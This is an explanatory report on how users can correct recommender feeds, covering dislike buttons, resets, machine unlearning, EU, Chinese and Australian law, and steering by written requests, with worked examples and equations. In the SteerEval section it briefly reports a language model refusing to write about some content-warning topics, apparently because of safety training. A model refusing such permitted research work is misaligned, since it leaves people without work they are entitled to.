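The same problem affects the bot study described earlier, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran in early 2023. The list beside the video adjusted to the bots' new viewing faster than the homepage did, which may partly reflect the moderate video playing at the time. That can't be the only reason, or the list would have changed completely at the first moderate video. The homepage is better evidence of whether the profile has adjusted.

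In another experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues trained bots on 60 videos from a real person's history. One bot then continued with that person's history, while three others chose their next 60 videos from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the person's, and the gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right content. So at least for this kind of content, some of which YouTube has deliberately played down, people who stop seeking out an old interest can end up watching less of it without pressing any button.

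### How Google measures the response to a dislike

Outside researchers can observe only the final feed. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) tested part of a recommender from the inside. Nearly all the researchers worked for Google, and the recommender served an unnamed short-form content platform with billions of users. They changed its retrieval model, which picks hundreds of candidates.

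Retrieval models usually train only on items that people liked or watched. A dislike may appear in the user's record, but nothing in the training objective teaches the model to avoid similar items. Wang and colleagues added a second term that does this:

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_{i\in D_{\text{pos}}} r_i \log p(y_i\mid s_i)\;-\sum_{i\in D_{\text{neg}}} w_i \log\bigl(1-p(y_i\mid s_i)\bigr)$$

Here $p(y_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the model recommends item $y_i$ to a user with vector $s_i$, and $r_i$ and $w_i$ are weights. Training minimizes $\mathcal L$. The first sum covers items with positive feedback and falls as the model becomes more likely to recommend them, while the second covers items with negative feedback and falls as the model becomes less likely to do so. With a weight of 1, a disliked crime series adds 0.69 to the total if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but about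 0.01 if the probability is 0.01.

In reinforcement learning, the obvious way to register a dislike is a negative reward. Wang and colleagues explain why this is difficult with REINFORCE, the algorithm YouTube used in 2018. If an item has probability $p$ of being recommended, a reward of $-w$ adds $w \log p$ to the quantity that training minimises. The slope of this term with respect to $p$ is $w/p$, which is a million times $w$ when $p$ is one in a million. Most items in a huge catalogue have tiny probabilities, and such large updates can wreck the training. The new term that Wang and colleagues use instead has a slope of $w/(1-p)$, which stays close to $w$ when $p$ is small. Kuaishou's OneRec-V2 nevertheless gives disliked videos a reward of −1, so the difficulty can be overcome.

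To measure how strongly the model responds, the researchers simulated users who each went through 49 recommended items at random. At the fiftieth, they split each simulation into two branches with the same history. In one, the user watched the item for a long time. In the other, the user did the same and then pressed "dislike". If $q_0$ is the share of the next recommendations that resemble the item when there is no dislike, and $q_1$ is the share when there is one, then

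$$\text{responsiveness} = \frac{q_1-q_0}{q_0}$$

A recommendation counted as similar if it came from the same content cluster or, in a separate calculation, from the same creator. Across 2,000 simulations, a dislike did not reduce similar recommendations when the model ignored dislikes. When the model received dislikes as part of the user's record, recommendations from the same cluster fell by 22.7% and those from the same creator by 22.8%. When it also trained on dislikes with the new term, the reductions were 60.8% and 64.1%. If ten similar items would normally have appeared among the candidates, a dislike would leave about eight when the model only received dislikes as input and about four when it also trained on them.

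Like the copied accounts on TikTok, the two branches isolate the effect of one action. But this test measures only the next step, so it doesn't show how long the effect of a dislike lasts. It also leaves out the later stages of the recommender, which handle dislikes in their own ways.

The changes in live tests were much smaller. With the new term, dislikes on the homepage fell by 2.44% compared with a model that ignored them, and repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%. Adding dislikes to the record without training on them had no significant effect on the dislike rate. The later stages were probably already removing many unwanted items, which left less for the new term to improve.

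When Wang and colleagues also trained the model on skips, a measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.40%, and the number of people using the platform for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%. Training on what people don't want can therefore increase engagement, at least when the signal is as plentiful as skips.

### Why the same button gets such different results

"Not interested" may have worked better for the scripted accounts than for Mozilla's volunteers partly because the accounts rejected the same topic more often. An account that found an on-topic video on its homepage every time it checked would have pressed the button 40 times within a few hours. If each press removed 5% of the remaining recommendations on that topic, a person who pressed once would hardly notice, but 40 presses would remove 87%, almost exactly the reduction that Liu, Wu and Resnick found.

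People also keep using YouTube after they reject a video. Mozilla's volunteers could watch something similar the next day, or press YouTube's own buttons as well as the extension's, and both would make differences between the groups harder to detect. A scripted account on YouTube only refreshed its homepage between presses. The TikTok experiment suggests that what people do after rejecting a video matters, because returning to a topic brought it back in a third of the runs even after "Not interested".

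The studies also counted different things. The scripted accounts rejected a whole topic, and the researchers counted anything on that topic. Mozilla counted videos similar to one that a person had rejected, and a system can't easily tell why the person rejected it. If Ruth rejects a crime series, she may be tired of the genre, dislike the lead actor or have seen the series before. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model meant to reduce this uncertainty by classifying the reasons for negative feedback. When deployed on a commercial video platform, the model reduced the rate of quick skips by 9.4% and raised average watch time by 6.2%.

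These differences don't fully explain why the studies ranked the two best-known buttons in opposite order. Among the scripted accounts, about 7 of 200 homepage recommendations were still on topic after "Not interested", compared with 36 of 200 after "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla found the channel button more effective, even when it counted only similar videos from other channels. YouTube may treat a single press of "Don't recommend channel" as the stronger signal, while repeated presses of "Not interested" on one topic may have more effect. Nobody has tested this explanation, and all of these YouTube experiments took place between 2021 and early 2023, so the buttons may work differently now.

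Even a button that works can disappoint, because people notice the unwanted recommendations that remain and can't see the ones it prevented. At Mozilla's baseline of 2.3%, someone who sees 500 recommendations would get 11 or 12 that are too similar to a given video they have rejected. If the button prevented almost half of them, six or seven would still appear. One of Mozilla's survey respondents had spent a long time rejecting music theory videos, which had fallen from half of the homepage to about a sixth. A reduction of two thirds would count as a clear success in an experiment, but this person was still getting the videos and rejecting them.

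## What does a reset erase, and who must offer one?

Ruth could reject crime series one at a time all summer and still have a profile built largely on the 120 crime items she clicked on over the winter. A reset would discard all or part of that profile and make the app start learning again. Instagram and TikTok offer a reset for the whole feed. YouTube lets people delete the viewing history behind their recommendations, and Spotify lets them exclude particular playlists and tracks from what it calls a "taste profile".

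The table compares the four controls. The Instagram details come from Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* and TechPP's *How to Reset Instagram Feed* (2025). The TikTok details come from Dave's Computer Tips' *How to Refresh TikTok For You Feed*, which reproduces the text of the app's confirmation screens. The main sources for YouTube and Spotify are Google's *View, delete or turn watch history on or off* and Spotify's *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile*.

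| Control | What it clears | What stays | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: reset suggested content | Recommendations in Explore, Reels and the main feed | Follows, likes and comments | No |
| TikTok: refresh the "For You" feed | "For You" recommendations, which restart from popular videos | The "Following" feed, account page and inbox | No |
| YouTube: delete watch history | The influence of the deleted videos, plus searches from the same period | Requests made through other controls, such as one for fewer Shorts | Google describes no way to restore deleted history |
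| Spotify: exclude a playlist or track | Some or all of the influence of past and future plays | The list of recently played music | Yes |

Meta began testing Instagram's reset in November 2024. During a reset, the app shows users the accounts they follow so that they can drop any they no longer want. This step could matter a great deal, because on X the accounts people had followed while using the algorithmic feed kept filling their chronological feeds. Metricool's *How to Reset Your Instagram Algorithm* adds that users can also review their advertising topics. Meta's announcement doesn't mention any effect on advertising or specify whether the company deletes the old viewing records or only stops using them for recommendations.

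TikTok announced its refresh in March 2023 for people whose recommendations no longer felt relevant, according to ChannelX's *New feature to refresh TikTok For You feed* (2023). According to the confirmation screen, users' feeds, and possibly their ads, will become more personalised as they interact. TikTok does not promise there to delete existing advertising data. Search Engine Journal notes that users who want a smaller change can delete single videos from their TikTok watch history, so that those videos no longer count towards future recommendations. They can also filter out keywords and hashtags, which removes matching videos from the feed but does not necessarily change the profile.

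None of the four companies says its control clears a user's age or location. Kuaishou's OneRec takes age and gender as inputs, so a system like it could still base recommendations on them after a reset that cleared only viewing records.

On YouTube, Ruth could delete the crime videos and keep the rest of her history. She could also turn her history off before watching a crime programme with a friend, so that it wouldn't affect her recommendations. Google's *Manage your recommendations & search results* suggests turning it off when researching a school project on a subject that doesn't interest you. The setting also applies to YouTube Music on the same account, according to Google's *How to view, delete, or pause watch history in YouTube Music*. Someone who clears their history and leaves it off gets no homepage recommendations, as Google's *View, delete, or turn on or off watch history* explains.

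Spotify's control is the only one of the four that users can fully reverse. According to Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), engineers built the exclusion into the systems that compute the profile, so it applies to the home page, search, radio and weekly playlists without separate changes to each. Two parts of the app, Home Shortcuts and Recently Played, still use the unfiltered data. The control covered only playlists at first. Spotify added individual tracks in October 2025, according to VICE's *Spotify Now Lets You Exclude Songs From Taste Profile*.

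Spotify is unclear about how much an exclusion removes. It says that excluded listening will have "less impact", but also gives the example of sleep music that "won't affect" personalised playlists. A song on an excluded playlist still counts when someone plays it elsewhere in the app. Users can't exclude an artist or a genre, so with a similar control on her app, Ruth would have to exclude crime series one by one.

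### The price of starting again

In the earlier example, Ruth's app showed her one documentary in every twenty recommendations and took about 275 recommendations to discover that she now preferred them. Suppose she resets it instead. The app knows nothing about her, so it starts from the average viewer, who clicks on 50% of crime items and 30% of documentaries, and it counts those rates as ten showings of each genre. (These numbers are invented too.) After $N$ recommendations, its estimates are

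$$\text{crime: } \frac{5+0.285N}{10+0.95N} \qquad \text{documentaries: } \frac{3+0.03N}{10+0.05N}$$

The estimates cross after about 36 recommendations, so the reset saves Ruth most of the wait. But a feed that restarts from popular videos can begin with the genre a user is trying to leave, and crime is popular enough to fill Ruth's feed at first. If the app never explored, the estimates would never cross, because the crime estimate would fall towards her true rate of 0.30 without going below it.

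A full reset saves time, but it also discards what the app had got right. If it had learned over the winter that Ruth dislikes dubbed series and prefers short episodes, it would have to learn both again. In the meantime, she would probably see a lot of hits, since Aridor and colleagues attribute their Netflix results to recommenders falling back on hits when they have little data about a viewer. Deleting only the crime items would take longer but erase less of what the app had got right.

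A reset doesn't change Ruth's taste. If she still clicked on 60% of crime items, the app's estimate for crime would climb from 0.50 to 0.58 within 50 showings, nearly restoring her old profile. The same would happen if she were trying to give up crime series but couldn't resist them.

A real platform may need little watching to do the same. In the TikTok and YouTube experiments described earlier, one topic soon filled at least a fifth of the scripted accounts' feeds, although neither experiment tested a full reset followed by renewed watching. A journalist at Android Authority predicted that Instagram would soon relearn users' tastes after a reset.

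### Whether resets do what they promise

There seems to be no published independent audit of Instagram's reset or TikTok's refresh. The Mozilla Foundation says in a guide to TikTok's algorithm that the refresh gets rid of old recommendations "in theory". The closest evidence is Liu, Wu and Resnick's YouTube test, in which deleting the watch history worked for three topics but left most of the antireligious videos on the homepage. With so few accounts per topic, the exception could be chance, or YouTube may have kept some other trace of what the accounts had watched.

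An audit could compare a reset account with a new one registered with the same age and location. Both would play the same videos, including some on the old topic. If that topic grew faster in the reset account's feed, the platform must have kept something from before the reset. The researchers would need many pairs of accounts, because platforms constantly test different versions of their apps on different users. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom had this problem when it checked whether Meta had made court-ordered changes. The group reports in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that it often couldn't tell whether an unexpected screen was a test version, a bug or a failure to comply.

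### Removing one person from a shared model

Ruth's clicks have also shaped a model that the app uses for everyone. On a system like YouTube's from 2018, emptying her vector wouldn't change the videos' vectors or the neural network that computes user vectors from what people watch. Whatever her clicks contributed to either would remain. Meta, Google and Spotify don't mention trained models in their descriptions of these controls.

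The surest way to remove her influence is to delete her records and retrain the whole model from scratch, which is very expensive for a large platform. Researchers in machine unlearning look for cheaper ways to reach the same result, or something close to it. One general method, called SISA, divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. When someone asks for deletion, the company retrains only the models whose shards contained that person's data.

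Dividing the data at random works badly for recommenders, which learn by comparing people with similar records. If Ruth is in one shard and most viewers like her are in others, her shard's model has few similar viewers to learn from. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this problem in *Recommendation Unlearning* with a method called RecEraser, which groups similar users, items or interactions into shards of balanced size. It trains a model on each shard and learns how much weight to give each model for each prediction. After a deletion, it retrains the affected shard's model and the part that combines the models.

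In tests on film ratings and business reviews, RecEraser was more accurate than SISA but generally less accurate than a single model trained on all the remaining data. Using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion, but it also leaves each model with less training data. If RecEraser groups users into shards, all of Ruth's records are in one shard. If it groups interactions instead, her crime viewing and her documentary viewing may be in different shards, and deleting all her records would mean retraining several models.

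The savings also shrink as more people ask. With $S$ shards of equal size and $k$ users whose data are each in one random shard, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}\right]$$

With ten shards, one request means retraining one shard, ten mean retraining between six and seven, and thirty mean retraining nearly all of them. A platform with hundreds of millions of users would probably receive far more than thirty requests in the time it takes to retrain.

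Later methods avoid retraining by estimating how the model's parameters would have differed without the deleted records and adjusting them directly. A standard version, for a model with parameters $\hat\theta$ trained on $n$ records, removes record $z$ with

$$\hat\theta_{-z} \approx \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta)$ is the direction of parameter change that most increases the model's error on that record, and $H$ describes how sharply the total error curves around the current parameters. The update roughly undoes the fitting that the record caused. It is fast but approximate, and for a large neural network it is hard to prove that nothing of the record remains.

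Unlearning would do almost nothing for Ruth's feed. She is one viewer among millions, and the model would still have learned from everyone else that people who finish one crime series tend to start another. Unlearning mainly protects the privacy of people who don't want a company to keep using what it learned from their viewing.

### What the law gives users

Laws on recommenders mostly concern the feed. They require companies to explain it or to offer a version without profiling. Profiling broadly means using personal data to predict what someone will like or do.

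| Law | Disclosure | Feed without profiling | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Yes | No, but any choice of feeds must be easy to find and use | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | No | Yes, on very large platforms | No |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 17 | No | No | Partly, through erasure of personal data on certain grounds |
| China's recommendation rules, Article 17 | Only when an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights | Yes, or a way to switch recommendations off | Partly, through deletion of user tags |
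| Australia's Digital Duty of Care law | Not its main purpose | Yes, as a choice of default feed | No |

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms the main parameters of their recommenders, why those parameters matter, and any options users have for changing them. If a platform offers several options for ordering the feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the app where the feed appears. Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender.

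Neither article requires a platform to delete a profile. Ruth could spend a month on a feed without profiling, switch back and get the same crime recommendations as before. Webwise's *How to reset your algorithm*, an Irish guide for parents, says the Act gives users options to "reset or depersonalise" their feeds, but the law requires only the option to depersonalise. The Act's definition of an online platform covers services that publish material supplied by their users, so a streaming app that shows only series it has licensed would probably fall outside both articles.

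### The Dutch case against Meta

Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025 because Facebook and Instagram made the feed without profiling hard to find and didn't keep it on after a user chose it. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, explains that the apps switched users back to the profiled feed whenever they started a new session or moved between sections. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this breached Articles 27(3) and 38.

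The judge reasoned that choosing a feed takes a deliberate action, so opening another section of the app can't count as a decision to reverse it. Having to choose again every time also tires users out, which the court considered contrary to Article 25, the Act's ban on manipulative design. The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when they changed section or reopened the app, and to make the option easy to reach on the Facebook homepage, Instagram's Android homepage and the Reels sections of both services. The order concerned users in the Netherlands (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*).

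The case was urgent because of the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October. Meta argued that any measures should end after the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. An appeal court suspended enforcement until 31 December, so the remedy came too late for the election. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users were due to wait until mid-March while the company fixed technical problems.

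On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new limit after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50.

This appeal is weaker support for the ruling than it may seem, because Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the law. The judges mainly considered whether the case was urgent and how large the penalty should be. Meta still disputes the finding and plans to contest it in full proceedings. A spokesperson said the company was confident it complied with the Act, according to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*.

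The court rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that Instagram users wouldn't recognise a small "v" symbol as a menu leading to the feed without profiling, because the judges thought the symbol was common enough. The group also complained that choosing that feed removed useful functions from the apps, but the court didn't rule on this because the group had never attached a specific claim to it. A platform could therefore follow the orders and still make its alternative feed less pleasant to use.

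Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. In August 2026, Bits of Freedom wrote that Meta seemed to be following all the orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time. According to Fabbri, the European Commission has not issued guidance on how such controls should look. The Dutch government said in a parliamentary answer published by Officiële Bekendmakingen that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the Act. EDRi acknowledges in *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026) that users in other EU countries have to wait for now.

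### Erasing data and deleting tags

The EU's right to erasure comes closer to a reset. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, including when the company no longer needs the data, when it processed the data unlawfully, or when the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis. People can also object to the processing, and the company must then erase the data unless it has overriding grounds to keep it.

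Wanting different recommendations is not one of these grounds. If Ruth's app relied on her consent to personalise her feed, she could withdraw it, have her viewing records erased and then consent again, which would amount to a reset. If the app relied on its contract with her instead, it could argue that it still needed the records to provide the service. The law doesn't require the app to offer a button that does all this in one step.

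It is also uncertain how far erasure extends to a shared model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities should judge case by case. If a recommender's model counted as containing Ruth's personal data, a company might have to retrain it or use some form of unlearning.

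China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, go further by requiring companies to let users choose or delete the tags used to target them. If Ruth's app had tagged her as a crime fan, deleting the tag would be a partial reset. Article 17, which contains this requirement, also makes companies offer either recommendations that don't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off.

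The rule suits systems that describe people in words better than systems that use vectors, where no single number has to represent crime. If a company deleted a visible tag but kept the user's viewing history, its system could infer the same interest again. Article 17 doesn't expressly require the company to delete the history too.

### Choosing a default feed

In late 2026, Australia's parliament passed a law that will let people opt out of personalised recommendations in their default social media feeds. The Senate approved it by 36 votes to 23, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. The Standard's *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech* reports that the law takes effect after 12 months and that companies that break it face fines of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever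 is greater.

The original Australian proposal offered users a choice between personalised recommendations and posts only from accounts they follow, though The Indian Express' *Australia may let users switch off algorithmic feeds* described it as an option to "reset" feeds. Platforms would have to ask both new and existing users to choose, whereas the personalised feed usually stays on until someone finds the setting to turn it off.

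Even a prominent choice may not change much. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, reported in The Standard's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), only about one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations. Someone in Ruth's position might well leave them on, since she wants recommendations based on her taste and objects only to those based on last winter's.

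## Can users correct a recommender by telling it what they want?

Ruth can reject crime titles with a button or wipe her profile with a reset, but neither lets her tell the app that she now wants documentaries. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) points out that most tools for controlling a feed only remove content. Several platforms now also let people ask for more of something. Some show an editable list of the topics the system has inferred from a person's behaviour, and some accept requests in the person's own words.

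A list would show Ruth part of her profile, so she could see "crime" at the top and remove it. In a written request, she could also ask for something no list of topics would include, such as documentaries short enough to finish before bed.

### What Meta and its rivals offer

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a tool called "Your Algorithm". It uses AI to summarise the topics behind a person's recommendations, and the person can add topics or type what they want to see more or less of. According to Social Media Today (2026), Instagram began a limited test in October 2025 and launched the tool in the United States on 10 December for Reels, its short-video section. It extended the tool to the Explore page on 15 April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June. A change made in one place applies to all three. Some recommended posts now carry a label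 naming the topic behind them, such as "From Running".

Tessa Lyons, a vice president of product at Instagram, says in Good Morning America's *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature* (2025) that people can remove any interests the system got wrong. Ruth's problem is a little different, because her app correctly identified her interest in crime last winter. Instagram doesn't specify whether a removed topic can return if the person keeps watching it.

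On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, people can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and ask for more or less of a topic. The request changes their feed for three days, and anyone who reposts it gets the same change, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). The feature launched in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Someone who wants to see less about gambling has to say so publicly. Connor Hayes, who runs Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that the system rejects some requests, for instance when Threads doesn't have enough posts on the topic.

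Facebook followed in October 2026 with its own "Your algorithm" page, which people open from the menu on any post. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked and let them answer in their own words. The answer could help clarify why they rejected a post. Meta says that the ranking combines this text with everything the system already infers from behaviour, so a request is one of many influences on the feed.

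In January 2026, Leech surveyed tools for adjusting recommendations in *How to train your algorithm*. YouTube was then testing a chatbot that takes requests for videos, in English and on desktop computers in the United States. Elon Musk had promised that by December 2025 people would be able to adjust their X feeds by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, but Leech doesn't report that X had kept this promise. The TikTok and Spotify controls described earlier are narrower, because TikTok's filters block chosen keywords and Spotify's exclusions reduce the influence of chosen tracks and playlists. Users of Bluesky, a rival to X, can build whole feeds from topics, keywords and authors with outside tools such as Skyfeed and Graze.

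### After a request expires

A three-day request can have a lasting effect if the recommender learns from the user's behavior during those three days. Hayes says that if people engage with many of the requested posts, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them that kind of post.

In the earlier example, Ruth's app estimated her interest in crime at 0.60, from 200 items, and in documentaries at 0.20, from 10. Suppose she requests documentaries and the app shows her 60 in three days, of which she clicks on 36. The documentary estimate rises to 38/70, or about 0.54, which is still below 0.60, so the app returns to crime when the request expires. But she now clicks on only 30% of crime items, and after about 47 more of them the crime estimate also falls to 0.54 and the app switches to documentaries. Without the request, an app that never explored would not have switched.

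A request for less crime content would give the app less information. If the app hid crime for three days and showed comedies instead, it would gain no new evidence about crime or documentaries, so both estimates would be unchanged on the fourth day.

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a more permanent arrangement, in which the user's settings would keep a log of every instruction. The user could revise the instructions later and strengthen or weaken each one with "up" and "down" buttons. Ruth could keep her request for documentaries active all summer and weaken it in the autumn.

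Another proposal is to let users choose whether recommendations rely more on their recent or long-term behaviour. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a mock-up of TikTok with this setting. In Ruth's example, counting only the last 50 showings of each genre cut the wait from 275 recommendations to 67, so such a setting could help her a great deal. The 19 people who tried the mock-up said in interviews that they wanted to actively influence personalisation. But the mock-up had no recommender behind it, so the interviews can't show how much the setting would change a real feed.

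### How CTRL-Rec turns a request into a score

Meta's announcements don't disclose how much weight a request gets. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, publish a method in which the weight is explicit. Like X's ranker, many recommenders score an item with a weighted sum of predicted reactions. CTRL-Rec adds one more term:

$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \text{score}_{\text{base}}(u,i) + w\,v(u,i,r)$$

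Here $u$ is the user, $i$ the item and $r$ the request. The function $v$ estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item given the request, and $w$ is the weight on that estimate.

Suppose Ruth asks for documentaries, and the base score is 0.6 for a crime series and 0.2 for a documentary. If the crime series gets 0.1 for fit to her request and the documentary gets 0.9, the documentary ranks higher only when $w$ is above 0.5. With a lower weight, the app could interpret her request correctly and still recommend the crime series. Platforms typically choose such weights by testing different versions on live users, so a company that judged the versions by engagement might choose a low weight.

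To get $v$, CTRL-Rec collects a limited number of judgements in advance from a large language model about how well items fit requests, then trains models that need less computation to imitate them. Asking the language model about every item would be more direct, but a catalogue of a billion items would require a billion judgements for each request.

First, a language model reads the rating histories of real people and invents requests they might make. The requests fall into ten categories, one of which is for changing tastes ("I used to like X, now I want Y") and describes Ruth exactly. A second language model then scores how well randomly chosen films fit each request. This produced 220,000 training examples. Finally, two smaller models learn to reproduce the scores. One turns the user and the request into a vector $f(u,r)$, the other turns each film into a vector $g(i)$, and training adjusts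 them until

$$v(u,i,r) \approx f(u,r)^\top g(i)$$

The system can compute the film vectors ahead of time. When a request arrives, it computes one new vector and compares it with the stored ones, as in the retrieval step described earlier. The request can therefore influence retrieval as well as ranking, and can bring in documentaries that Ruth's old profile would have kept out. Carroll and colleagues estimate that with ten million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, the method needs at least 100 million times less computation than asking a language model about every item.

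### Trying written requests on films

The first experiment tested how closely a request could make one person's top ten films resemble another's. Carroll and colleagues drew random pairs of users from MovieLens, a large public set of film ratings. For each pair, the simulation searched for the genre and decade filters that brought the first user's list closest to the second's. A language model then added written requests and revised them up to three times. The requests removed about 30% of the difference left after filtering when the two lists started out similar, and up to about 45% when they started out far apart.

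A person probably couldn't do much better than these figures. The language model had access to the target list, and the experiment kept its most successful request, whereas Ruth has only a rough idea of what she wants.

In the second experiment, 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, looked for films they would like. Each spent eight minutes using only genre and decade filters and eight minutes using those filters plus written requests. The researchers varied the order so that the advantage of coming second would not always go to the same version.

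| Measure | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Easy to express preferences (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort needed (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |

The differences in effort and in "Interested" clicks were not statistically significant, but the other differences were. The study had too few participants to rule out a moderate fall in engagement. It also measured engagement by whether people pressed a button, because nobody watched a film during the session.

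The request had a weight of 0.995. Carroll and colleagues describe the calculation as an interpolation, so past ratings presumably had the remaining 0.005. They ranked each film by its fit to the request and by past ratings, then applied the weights to the ranks because this worked better than using the raw scores. One place in the first ranking therefore counted as much as 199 places in the second. MovieLens has about 87,000 films, so past ratings could still reorder the best few hundred matches, but they could hardly bring back a genre that the request had pushed down thousands of places.

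A streaming service or social network might choose a much lower weight, which could reduce satisfaction. The participants were also film enthusiasts who had set aside time to look for something to watch, which is closer to searching than to scrolling through a feed. No one has tested whether CTRL-Rec's changes to someone's recommendations last after weeks of ordinary viewing.

### Where written profiles fail to steer

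Some experimental recommenders store a user's taste profile as text that the user can edit. A language model writes the profile by summarising what the user has watched, and the system ranks items by how well they fit it. For example, a user could replace "enjoys dark crime dramas" with "wants documentaries".

In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) measured the steerability of such systems, meaning how far an edit to a user's profile changes the recommendations as the user intended. They generated each profile from 50 films that a MovieLens user had reviewed, and usually edited it by adding one sentence asking for more or less of a topic. The system ranked the same 100 films, 50 of which fitted the topic, before and after the edit. They tested 94 topics, each on ten users: 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as whether a dog dies.

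Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen on-topic film ranks above a randomly chosen off-topic one. With 50 off-topic films in each list, a 0.02 change in AUC means the average on-topic film moves by one place. The table converts the published results into places.

| System | After a request for more | After a request for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model scores each film | Up 2.4 places | Down 1.3 places |
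| The same, genres only | Up 5.5 places | Down 3.3 places |
| The same, content warnings only | Up 1.6 places | Down 0.8 places |
| The same, told which films fit the topic | Up 6.5 places | Down 8.4 places |
| Embeddings compare the profile with each film | Up 3.2 places | Up 2.4 places |

The most striking failure is in the last row, where a request for less of a topic moved the topic up when the system compared embeddings. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, even to reject it, makes the profile's text more similar to films about that topic. If Ruth's app worked this way, writing "no more crime series" could get her more of them. CTRL-Rec also compares embeddings, but it trains them on requests that include exclusions, so it may avoid the problem. Its two main experiments don't give separate results for requests for less of a topic.

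Having a language model score each film avoided this reversal on average, but the effects were small. Ruth would hardly notice if crime films dropped by one or two places in a list of 100. Requests for less of a topic moved it down in only 76 of 94 cases, while requests for more moved it up in 89.

The requests had little effect largely because the language model had too little information about the films. It saw only each film's title and a short description, which rarely reveals whether a dog dies, and a request to avoid such films moved them by about a twentieth of a place in the ranking. Adding labels that showed which films fitted the topic made requests for less about six times as effective. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also small, and a larger or newer one would probably recognise more films. Ruth's request should be easier to follow, since films' genres are better known than their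 plot details.

Some requests failed before the ranking stage. Zhou and colleagues left out 53 further content warnings because the language model often refused to write about them or misinterpreted them, especially when the request was to see more of a subject such as prejudice or graphic imagery. The model's safety training probably caused this.

Rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, moving unwanted topics down by 1.9 places instead of 1.3. An added sentence leaves the old text in place, so Ruth's profile might list crime dramas as a like in one line and a dislike in the next. But a rewrite takes more effort. Both methods seem to preserve the user's other tastes, which a full reset would have discarded. In a sample of the tests, the film that the user had watched next moved by no more than 3.4 places on average among 50 comparable films.

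### Sliders for political news

*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people used an editable profile with a working recommender. Between September and December 2021, 102 American voters each read political news for about an hour and voted 30 articles up or down. The articles came from 41 news sources and had ratings from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative).

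Half of the participants could only vote. The other half also had sliders for 11 topics, such as abortion and taxes. The sliders showed each topic's share of the 200 top-ranked articles and the average political position of those articles, and participants could move them to change either. The system took people to the sliders after every five articles and after three down-votes in a row.

The recommender combined behaviour with stated wishes according to a fixed formula:

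$$s = 0.4\,s_r + 0.6\cdot\frac{\text{Sim}(u_t,a_t)+\text{Sim}(u_s,a_s)}{2}$$

Here $s_r$ is the predicted chance of an up-vote, learned from the person's votes. The other part measures how well the article matches the person's interests ($u_t$ against $a_t$) and political positions ($u_s$ against $a_s$). Both groups stated these in a questionnaire at the start, but only the slider group could change them later.

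Liu and colleagues measured how extreme a feed was by its articles' average distance from 0. They divided participants into thirds by how extreme their feeds were at the start.

| Feed at the start | Change with sliders | Change with votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| Most extreme third | −0.40 | −0.01 |
| All participants | −0.20 | −0.08 |

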